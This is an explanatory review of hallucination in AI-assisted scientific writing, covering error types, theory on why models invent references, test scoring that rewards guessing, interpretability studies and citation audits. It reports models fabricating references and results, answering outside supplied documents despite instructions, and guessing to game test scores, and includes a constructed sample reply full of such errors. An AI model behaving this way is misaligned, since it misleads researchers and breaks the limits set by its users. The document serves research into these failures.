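# Hallucination in AI-Assisted Scientific Writing, and Whether Restricting a Model to a Laboratory's Own Data Reduces It

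## What hallucination means in a scientific paper, and three ways to restrict a model

A language model is a computer program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Many scientists now draft and edit papers with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which all run on language models. These models sometimes produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, which researchers call hallucination. In a scientific paper, a hallucination may be a reference to a nonexistent article or an invented measurement.

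A common remedy for hallucination is to restrict the model. A developer can train it on a narrower body of text, software can find real literature and give it to the model before it answers, or a laboratory can instruct it to use only certain papers and data. Whether any of these works depends partly on the type of error, because a measure that stops invented references may not stop exaggerated conclusions.

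Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Meta, instead compares the output with the model's training text and the user's input. On this definition, a model hallucinates if it reads a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics in Cape Town and answers "Paris" when asked where the document puts them, even though the Games really took place in Paris. A model whose training text ends in 2023 and that names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics is out of date rather than hallucinating. Scientific writing needs both standards, because readers want to know whether a statement is true and whether the study's evidence supports it. A workable definition is therefore a statement presented as fact that neither the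 world nor the material supplied to the model supports.

### Five errors in one passage

Suppose a laboratory stores one enzyme for a week at three temperatures, with three samples at each, and records the enzyme's activity. The laboratory also notes that it measured protein with the Bradford assay, a standard dye test.

| Storage temperature | Activity on day 0 (units per mg) | Activity on day 7 (units per mg) |
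|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | 50 | 48 |
| 25 °C | 50 | 40 |
| 37 °C | 50 | 20 |

The laboratory gives the table and notes to a model and asks for a short Results and Discussion. An invented but typical reply might run:

> After seven days, the enzyme retained 96% of its activity at 4 °C and 40% at 37 °C. At 50 °C, activity fell to 3 units per mg. We measured protein by the method that Bradford published in the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* in 1979. The enzyme lost activity because the protein unfolded. Halvorsen and Lindqvist found the same pattern in "Thermal decay of stored hydrolases", in the *Journal of Enzyme Storage*. Refrigeration therefore preserves enzymes in long-term storage.

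The opening sentence is sound. Its percentages are not in the table, but 48 divided by 50 is 96% and 20 divided by 50 is 40%. The figure for 50 °C is an *invented result*, a number or finding that is neither in the study's data nor derivable from them. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting manuscripts from supplied evidence, uses the same criterion for numbers: a number counts as fabricated if it matches no supplied value and no simple derivation of one.

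Bradford's article is real, but it appeared in *Analytical Biochemistry* in 1976. The sentence therefore contains a *misdescribed reference*, which cites a real work with the wrong authors, year, journal or identifier. The citation of Halvorsen and Lindqvist is a *fabricated reference*, because no such work exists.

The sentence about unfolding is an *unsupported claim*, a statement that the cited source or the supplied data do not back. Heat unfolds many proteins, and the explanation may well be right, but the laboratory measured the enzyme's activity, not its structure. Citing a real paper would fix the sentence only if that paper showed unfolding in this enzyme. The last sentence is an *overstatement*, a conclusion broader or more certain than the evidence allows. It covers all enzymes over an indefinite period, but the data come from one enzyme over one week.

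Published counts do not always distinguish misdescribed references from fabricated ones. *CiteAudit* (2026) treats a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all of its essential details: title, authors, identifier, venue and year. The Bradford reference would count as hallucinated under that definition, but not under the more conservative one in *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers. That audit counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no corresponding publication and the entry contains verifiably fabricated information.

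The choice affects which errors appear most common. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited references produced by several models. Of the unverified references, 58.3% were probably real works that narrowly missed the matching threshold, and only 6.0% resembled no indexed publication. But *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classes 66% of 100 fabricated citations from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, as entirely invented. The figures are compatible because the first study's sample included everything that failed an automatic match, while the second's included only citations already identified as fabricated in conference papers.

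### Trained knowledge and supplied material

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give useful answers.

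This procedure does not look up references. Bradford's article is among the most cited in science, so its title is a highly probable continuation of "Bradford, 1976". After the name of an obscure enzymologist, the same calculation still produces a string of tokens that reads like a title, but there may be no article with that title.

A model's *trained knowledge* is what it can reproduce from its weights, without looking anything up. *Supplied material* is the papers, data and notes that a user gives it for a task. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls these parametric and contextual knowledge. Supplied material enters the calculation as part of the text so far and can shift the probabilities a great deal. It cannot replace the weights, because they also carry the English grammar and the meaning of terms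 like "units per mg" that the model needs to write even one sentence about the data.

When supplied text conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model's answer may follow either one. Augenstein reports that models often ignore the supplied text. Her group also found, against expectation, that altered documents changed models' answers more easily on facts that never change than on facts that change often. With realistic retrieved documents, models rejected the supplied text less often than artificial tests had suggested. But they followed long documents less faithfully than short ones, which may matter for a laboratory, whose folder of papers and notes is usually long.

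### Three ways to restrict a model

*Narrowing the training text* affects the model's weights. A developer can train a model from scratch on, say, biomedical articles alone. A laboratory cannot do this with its own output, because a few hundred papers are far too little text for a model to learn a language. It can instead train an existing model further on chosen text, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning adjusts the existing weights but does not erase what the model learned in earlier training.

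*Retrieval grounding* adds a search step before the model answers, in which software fetches documents for the model to read and cite.

A *source-only rule* is an instruction to use only supplied material and to mark whatever that material does not cover. The version in *Paper Pilot* restricts citations to the provided papers, prohibits fabrication, and requires a "TBD" placeholder for any subtopic the papers do not support. With such a rule, the user supplies material, forbids other sources, and permits *abstention*, which means declining to answer or leaving a marked gap instead of guessing. Any of these changes could reduce errors without the others. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, lists permission to say "I don't know" first among the basic strategies and the restriction to provided documents among the advanced techniques. In an earlier version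 of the guide, Anthropic warned that these techniques do not eliminate hallucinations.

Retrieval grounding and source-only rules both leave a model's trained knowledge in place, though ordinary product descriptions make this easy to miss. Google's *Use chat in NotebookLM*, a help page for a tool that answers questions about uploaded documents, states that responses "only use data from your sources". Scientists likewise say that a model "only uses our data". The phrase usually describes an instruction, which does not change the model's weights.

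Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested such an instruction on six models, using 125 questions with answers drawn from the public database Wikidata. In one condition, the prompt contained no facts. When the instruction allowed the models to use their own knowledge, their answers scored 0.299 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures word overlap with the correct answer. When it told them to use only the provided facts, the score fell to 0.035. The weights were identical in both runs, so the models had the same knowledge, and the prompt's wording determined whether they used it. The stricter prompt also demanded a fixed answer format, which may account for part of the gap. A refusal scores as badly as a wrong answer on this scale, so the result shows that the instruction suppressed correct recall but not how much invention it suppressed.

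Instructions to rely on a collection of documents can also fail. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested three commercial retrieval products on the same 1,000 documents. The collection did not contain the answers to 18 of their questions, so a system confined to it should have declined to answer them. They put each of these questions to each product three times, for 54 trials per product. Google's product answered in 53 trials, even though its prompt included an instruction to rely on the collection and wording for declining. Of those answers, 33 were correct, which suggests that they came from the model's training. OpenAI's product, with the same prompt, answered in 12 trials. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 9, although it never received the instruction to decline.

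The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, and they used only 18 questions. Each product also ran on a different model, so the comparison cannot show why the products differed. It does show that a system told to stay within a collection can still answer from outside it almost every time. Those 33 correct answers were not hallucinations as defined above, because they matched facts about the world, but they still broke the rule. Do Rosario and colleagues call such breaches grounding violations. The same behavior would be more dangerous with a laboratory's unpublished measurements, because the model would not have learned the correct answers in training.

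### The 2023 proposal and a current industry claim

The case for restricting models to supplied material in science goes back to *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023). They point out that training text mixes true statements with opinions, jokes and falsehoods, and that a string that occurs often is more likely to reappear in an answer whether or not it is true. Human raters then steer the model towards answers that sound helpful. Raters can penalise obvious errors, but they cannot judge claims beyond their expertise. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell worried less about blatant hallucinations than about subtle inaccuracies and oversimplifications in a confident tone, which can persuade experts too. They also worried that users who see a model get the easily checked things right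 will stop questioning the rest.

Their remedy was for scientists to supply vetted facts and ask the model only to change their form, rather than use it as a source of facts. They called this zero-shot translation. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model specially for the material or task the user chooses. Their examples include turning bullet points into prose, writing code that draws a graph from data, and moving data between laboratory machines with incompatible formats.

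They illustrated the idea with the GDPR, the European data-protection law. When asked for a summary without any supplied material, ChatGPT 3.5 wrongly stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent. When given a vetted list of facts adapted from guidance by Britain's data-protection regulator, it correctly described consent as one of several legal bases. The list already contained the legal bases that the first summary got wrong, so the demonstration shows that a model can reproduce a correct fact from its input. With only one prompt of each kind, it cannot show how often a model does so.

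Mittelstadt and colleagues wrote that the method was no "silver bullet", and that false information can enter well-defined tasks because even translation draws on knowledge of the world. A model that writes code for an obscure software library, for example, may call functions that do not exist. Much of their argument depends on being able to check the output. A scientist who supplied the table above can compare the draft with it line by line and will find no row for 50 °C. This helps even if the model errs as often as before, provided that someone makes the comparison. It helps less with the closing sentence on refrigeration, where every underlying number is correct but the conclusion goes further than the numbers support.

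In *Writing with AI for Researchers*, a guide on the British website Dementia Researcher, Smith (2026) recommends using AI to edit and critique a researcher's own draft, and advises against using it as a ghostwriter.

Some vendors promise more. In pharmaphorum's *Controlling AI hallucinations*, Ome Ogbru, chief executive of the software company AINGENS, writes that organisations which confine a model to governed document libraries can "virtually eliminate the primary catalyst for fabricated information", by which he means the model's reliance on its broad training data. Ogbru also calls for expert review and for systems that acknowledge missing data, so he does not rely on confinement alone.

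A result from a consultancy seems to support his claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in HEOR Applications Through Retrieval Optimization and Context Engineering Techniques*, a November 2026 conference abstract on health economics by Singh, Kaur and colleagues, reported that experts found no hallucinated content in reports a model had written from 40 retrieved publications. The comparison model had no publications at all, and the better system also had improved search and a reworked prompt. A model with relevant papers to read ought to do better than one without them. The comparison doesn't show whether forbidding other sources adds anything, and the claim about confinement depends on that.

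### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical arguments can prove that errors must occur under stated assumptions. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate even for models trained on flawless text, but no such proof gives the error rate of a particular product. Measurements inside models can help trace an answer to its origin, but they require access to the weights. Augenstein found that two families of tracing methods gave different explanations of the same predictions. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause if only one thing varies. Canedo retracted his finding that supplying facts harmed answers to harder questions, because he had given the strict instruction only to the models that received facts. Audits of published papers count the errors that reached print, usually without establishing whether a person or a model made them. Evaluations of working systems show what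 a user would get, but seldom which component is responsible for the results.

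## Why models invent references: the mathematics and the evidence from inside models

Pretraining, a language model's initial training on a large body of text, produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a useful assistant. To explain hallucination, Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a base model makes errors because it must assign probability to statements it has never seen, and that some of these errors survive post-training because most tests reward guessing. Their mathematics predicts invented laboratory records better than it predicts invented references.

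### Writing a true statement and recognising one

The argument about pretraining compares writing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid problem. They prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in judging. If nothing in the training text helps a model tell true statements of some kind from false ones, it will write false ones.

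The proof starts from a finite set of plausible statements, some valid and the rest errors. The training text contains only valid ones. Half the statements in the judging test come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model acts as a judge through the probabilities it already assigns. If there are E possible errors, the judge accepts a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and otherwise rejects it. Corollary 1 of the paper then reads, in words:

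error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test statements that the judge gets wrong. V is the number of valid statements and E the number of erroneous ones, so V/E is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. For the statements that the model gives a probability above 1/E, it compares their total probability under the model with their total probability in the source of the training text.

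A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is also calibrated, though her forecasts are not very informative. The theorem requires less than full calibration, since δ compares totals at a single cut-off. Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the group too much or too little probability, scaling the whole group down or up would be an easy way for training to improve its predictions.

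The judge can make two kinds of mistake, and both imply errors in the model's writing. First, it may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2E) of the test, but the model writes an accepted one with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. Second, it may reject true statements because the model gives each of them a low probability. A calibrated model must still give all low-probability statements together about as much probability as they have in real text. The true ones can have a combined probability of at most V/E, so false ones make up the rest.

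Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no evidence favouring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one. The true date makes up half the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date passes the cut-off, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 363/364. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 364/365.

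The result applies to any method that fits a probability distribution to a body of text, whether or not the model writes one word at a time. It holds even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains many, and they can only add errors.

### Facts that appear only once

An earlier theorem estimates how many facts are like that birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) considered facts that follow no pattern, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They used Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist catches 100 insects, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch, Turing's method estimates a 20 in 100 chance that the next insect belongs to a new species.

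The same reasoning applies to text. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear exactly once, then about 20% of the birthday statements in future text will concern birthdays that the model has not seen. A calibrated model must therefore give unseen birthday statements about 20% of its probability. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% falls on falsehoods. For at least 99% of training sets, Kalai and Vempala obtain:

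hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The theorem assumes that the model writes without a prompt, and that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, contain no errors, and each hold at most one patternless fact. It also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, although a weaker version of the theorem relaxes this last assumption.

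Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and to training text that includes replies of "I don't know". They also proved that some calibrated models have error rates close to the share of facts that appear once in the training text, so the bound cannot rise much without further assumptions.

### References and laboratory records

References resemble patternless facts in that no rule gives a paper's title from its authors and year. But most papers appear more than once in a large body of text, because they are listed on their authors' web pages, in several indexes and in the reference lists of other papers. Kalai and Vempala concluded that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent titles, except perhaps those of very recent papers.

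Models still invent references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, attributes this to "poor models", meaning models that cannot represent a certain kind of fact well, however often the fact appears in training. Its example is the trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. A trigram model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, because both end in "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time across the two prompts, and more training text cannot help.

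A modern language model can look back much further, but it must fit millions of titles into the same weights that hold grammar and everything else. Kalai and colleagues note that it is less reliable than a database of publication titles filled from the same training text. Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for invented references, but their theorems do not show how much of the problem it accounts for. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models favor highly cited papers even more than human authors do, which fits this explanation. If the weights stored titles from the training text badly, looking them up should help. Kalai and Vempala concluded that it should help even when the database is built only from the training text.

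A paper's existence and its findings are separate facts. An index may repeat the title and abstract of a minor enzyme study a dozen times, but the buffer it used may appear only in the article itself. The error bound based on facts seen only once in training is therefore more relevant to unsupported claims about real papers than to fabricated references.

It is even more relevant to a laboratory's own records. A notebook entry giving the activity of one sample on one day usually appears only once. Suppose a laboratory trained a model on 1,000 such entries, 900 of which appear only once, and possible false entries vastly outnumber true ones. For a perfectly calibrated model, the 2024 bound gives 0.90 − 7/√1000, so at least about 68% of the entries the model wrote would be false, even though every entry it learned from was true.

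This figure illustrates the logic and is not a forecast. The 2025 theorem, which allows for prompts and abstention, subtracts a larger correction for small samples, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For fewer than about 8,000 examples, the correction exceeds 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Laboratory measurements also follow patterns. In the enzyme data from the previous section, activity fell as the storage temperature rose, so a model could reasonably estimate the activity at 30 °C. Batch numbers, dates and the last digit of a reading are closer to the patternless facts in the theorem. Even a good estimate for 30 °C would be an invented result if the model reported it as a measurement.

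Training only on true laboratory data therefore does not prevent invention. The theorems assume that every training statement is true, and the errors come from what the training text leaves out. For example, the enzyme table has no row for 50 °C, but a model trained only on that table would still have to give some probability to each possible reading when a user asked for one. Narrowing the training text could even increase invention, because a fact that the wider literature repeats many times may appear only once in a laboratory's files.

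### Copying, abstaining and breadth

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never makes an error, and neither does one that only repeats documents from an error-free training text. Kalai and colleagues point out that both are badly calibrated. The copying model assigns zero probability to statements outside its training text, although future text will contain some. Its miscalibration, δ, is about as large as the share of facts it has not seen, so subtracting δ from the bound leaves roughly zero.

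Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program that uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer what it can, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A laboratory could build a similar program that inserts values from a table into fixed sentences. This would prevent invented readings, but the program would be unable to write a discussion.

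Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They define innovation as giving any probability to statements outside the training text. They keep two assumptions from Kalai and Vempala, that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If at most 1,000 statements are true and a million are unseen, each unseen statement has at most a 0.1% chance of being true. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly write false ones, and if it concentrates on a few, those are almost certainly false. In this framework, a model is certain to avoid hallucination only if it never goes beyond its training text, however large that text is and whether or not the model is calibrated.

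The result depends on a narrow meaning of "fact". Das and Srivastava count a statement as true only if it belongs to the source of the training text, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. But a model that reads 50 and 48 in a table can correctly write "96%", even though the table doesn't contain that number, because arithmetic shows that it is right and the alternatives are wrong. The result excludes such cases by assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

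Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment with simple word-sequence models and 2,350 customer reviews. The share of outputs that were new closely tracked the share that human and AI judges did not accept as reviews. Das and Srivastava leave open whether this relation holds for modern systems, which are far more capable than the models they tested. They suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

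Related theory studies the trade-off between validity (avoiding false statements) and breadth (covering the full range of true ones). Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, express the two as precision and recall. If 100 true statements could go into a paper and a model writes 20 statements, 19 of them from that set, its precision is 19 out of 20, or 95%, and its recall is 19 out of 100, or 19%. A model that copies everything it sees has perfect precision, so theorists usually require new statements to make the problem interesting.

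When a learner sees only part of a language, the best earlier method that eventually stops making errors guarantees a recall of half that part. A learner that sees 20% of the sentences, for example, is guaranteed a recall of 10%. Strauss and colleagues proved that recall can sometimes be higher if the learner may keep making errors at a rate that falls towards zero. When the learner sees almost nothing, its recall can approach 100%, while the earlier method's guarantee approaches zero.

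These theorems concern infinite languages and unlimited time, so they don't give an error rate for a manuscript. The trade-off is still relevant to deciding which sections of a paper suit a restricted model. A results section needs little breadth because it mostly restates supplied numbers. A discussion section has to connect the results to other work and propose explanations, which a model that may only copy cannot do.

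### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain where a base model would invent. Santosh Vempala, presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in a talk, said that it could in principle reduce hallucination all the way to zero. He and his co-authors blame the tests for the remaining errors. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right:

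| Points for an error | Expected score for guessing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | 0 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess can never score worse than an abstention. With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of t, so a test designed to elicit answers only above 75% confidence should deduct three points for each wrong answer.

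*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a random guess has a positive expected score on a multiple-choice test, whereas guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some information about the answer. A random string of words will almost never match the title of a real paper, but a model that has learned an author's field and usual journals may occasionally guess one correctly. If the test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing therefore raises the model's expected score.

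Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, but if each error loses a point, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8.

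They then tested a simple safeguard on models from four companies. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each wrong answer lost a point. A developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the safeguard. Next, the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and told the models to make their best guess when wrong answers carried no penalty. The safeguard then improved all four models' scores, with or without a penalty.

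This experiment shows that common scores can discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard. It does not show whether any company rejected one for this reason or how much hallucination the tests have caused.

### Search, supplied text and published objections

Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues accept the evidence that search reduces hallucination, but they note that a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search finds no convincing answer. Search also doesn't help with mistakes that have causes other than missing facts. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

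The bounds above do not set a minimum error rate for a laboratory that supplies its own data and asks for a summary. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a text it has been given. Someone who can check each statement against the source could remove such errors by discarding the statements that fail. But Kalai and Vempala also report that models invent facts about supplied documents even when the prompt tells them to use nothing else.

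Many writers have called hallucination inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can avoid it by abstaining when it is uncertain. *Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal from December 2025, argues that a model cannot detect when it lacks a basis for an answer. On this view, a model produces "I don't know" like any other phrase, when the context resembles places in its training text where the phrase appeared. Better tests might change how often the model produces the phrase, but it still could not determine when the phrase was appropriate.

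*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides experimental evidence against the strong form of this objection. During training, researchers rewarded models for saying "I don't know." Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, especially in larger models. If the models had abstained at random, they would have given up correct answers at the same rate as wrong ones. The objection may well be right that abstention is a learned pattern, but the pattern is still useful if it appears mostly where the model would have been wrong.

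A model may invent a reference because it cannot retrieve the right one, or because training rewarded it for answering anyway. Kalai and colleagues name both causes, but *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that their experiments do not separate the two. The study proposes comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to retrieve an answer in either case, but the honest response differs.

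### How a familiar name can suppress "I don't know"

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, for a signal that it lacks the information needed to answer a question. They trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using components called features, which are easier to interpret. Features tend to become active for recognisable things, such as a particular person or a question about sport. The researchers then strengthened or weakened features in the original model and recorded how its answers changed.

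The researchers found features for declining to answer that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features that respond to familiar people and things suppress these default features. The model correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

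The same mechanism can produce a false reference. The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to say that it did not know. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton. It declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less familiar name who co-wrote the study. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default refusal. Weakening a few features that were more active for Karpathy than for Batson eventually made the model decline for Karpathy too.

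The answer about Karpathy is a misdescribed reference. It suggests that requests about well-known researchers are particularly risky, because a model may recognise a name without having learned the person's publications. The experiment also indicates that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a means of detecting missing knowledge, contrary to the claim that models have none. But this mechanism responds to familiarity, which is an imperfect guide to what the model can recall.

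If changing a feature changes the answer, that is good evidence that the feature matters for that prompt, but it does not show how many invented references in ordinary use arise this way. The second network only approximates the original, and the researchers wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) examined references on a larger scale. The researchers asked several models for references on 50 topics in eight citation styles, and compared each author, title, year and other detail with OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works. Signals inside the models helped to detect false details, but the patterns differed between kinds of detail, so a detector that works for authors may miss a wrong year. Suppressing selected neurons, the small units that make up the network, removed only some of the errors.

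### Trained knowledge and supplied text inside the model

Researchers have also looked inside models for the conflict between trained knowledge and supplied text. Two kinds of component do much of the processing in a language model. Attention heads carry information from earlier text, including supplied documents, to the word the model is about to write. Feed-forward layers process that information further and seem to hold much of the trained knowledge.

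*ReDeEP* (Sun et al., 2024) measured both influences in three Llama models as they answered from supplied documents. One score estimated how much the attention heads drew on the documents, and another estimated how much the feed-forward layers added from trained knowledge. In hallucinated passages, the models tended to draw weakly on the documents and strongly on trained knowledge. Strengthening the relevant attention heads and weakening the relevant feed-forward layers reduced hallucination.

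This fits Augenstein's report that models often ignore supplied text, but the scores are indirect because a feed-forward layer may be supplying either a false memory or the grammar and vocabulary that a correct sentence also needs. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a scientist who uses ChatGPT or Claude cannot apply it to a draft.

*FACTUM* (2026) compared correct and hallucinated citations in long answers that two Llama models wrote from supplied documents. In the 3-billion-weight model, correct citations appeared when all the measured components reinforced one another. In the 8-billion-weight model, the best detector used only the top 25% of components, and these contributed different kinds of information. Correct citations depended both on use of the documents and on stable combination of the information. The researchers concluded that no single theory of hallucinated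 citations fits both sizes. Commercial models are usually much larger, so it is not safe to assume that either pattern holds for them.

A model may also add a citation because the document and the question mention the same people, places or things, even if the document doesn't support the sentence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes an experiment on the 8-billion-weight Llama model using activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. Components spread across the model jointly determined whether it added a citation, and they relied heavily on these shared mentions rather than on a deeper comparison of meaning.

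That could be a serious weakness for a laboratory. If all 40 papers in its folder mention the same enzyme, a match on the enzyme's name does not distinguish the paper that measured unfolding from the 39 that did not. The experiment used one document at a time, so it did not test this case. The researchers also did not map the components that produced the answer, so their work does not show whether the model cites a document because it used that document.

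## Experiments that ask models for references from memory

If a model recalls some references and guesses others, researchers can estimate the proportions by asking it for references without letting it search, and then looking each one up. In an early study, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%.

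Both models are long out of date, but later studies disagree on the rate of false references. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) gives a published range of 18% to 95%. *GhostCite* (2026), which covers 13 models, reports that 14% of the references from a DeepSeek model were invalid, compared with 95% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan. The studies differ in the models they test, the tasks they set and how they define a false reference.

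### Twenty-six models and one missing reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. They asked for the title, authors, journal, year and either a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Repeated runs produced 24,518 usable responses.

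The researchers searched for every title in PubMed and three other indexes, reviewed possible matches by hand, and sorted the responses into four categories:

| Category | What the model supplied | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | A real title, with an identifier that leads to the same paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | A real title, but no identifier that leads to it | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | A title that matches no indexed paper | 55.4% |
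| Declined | A refusal to give a reference | 1.7% |

A verifiable reference could still have the wrong journal, year or authors. Only 14.9% of all responses were correct in every field. Subtracting these from the responses that named a real paper leaves 28.0%, which is roughly the share that misdescribed a real paper and almost twice the share that was fully correct.

The averages depend heavily on which models the researchers included. For the five models released in 2026, the fabrication rate was 35.3%, and 31.8% of responses were correct in every field. But one of the five, Mistral Small, fabricated 71.4% of the time. Without it, the rate for the other four would be about 24%. Results for individual models are more informative:

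| Model | Released | Verifiable | Fabricated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 24.2% | 61.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.1% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 34.6% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 76.6% | 13.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 52.3% | 36.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 77.6% | 18.5% | 0.3% |
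| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 75.8% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | April 2026 | 49.0% | 40.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 34.8% | 10.2% | 52.1% |

OpenAI's main models barely improved between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply with GPT-5.5. Topaz and colleagues point out that newer models may do better partly because their training data includes more recent text. Size also seems to matter, because whenever a developer supplied models of different sizes, the smallest gave the fewest verifiable references. Ministral 3B, a very small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time and never gave a verifiable one. This is consistent with limited capacity causing some of the fabrication, although models of different sizes may also differ in their training.

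The passages may have made the test unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the missing reference was one that Topaz's group had already identified as fabricated. The researchers wanted to see whether the same text would prompt another fabrication, and used the other 19 passages, which had real references, as controls. Some of the 50 passages may make claims that no real paper supports, in which case the best response would be to decline to give a reference. The researchers adjusted for differences in the mix of the two types that each model saw, but did not publish a separate rate for the controls.

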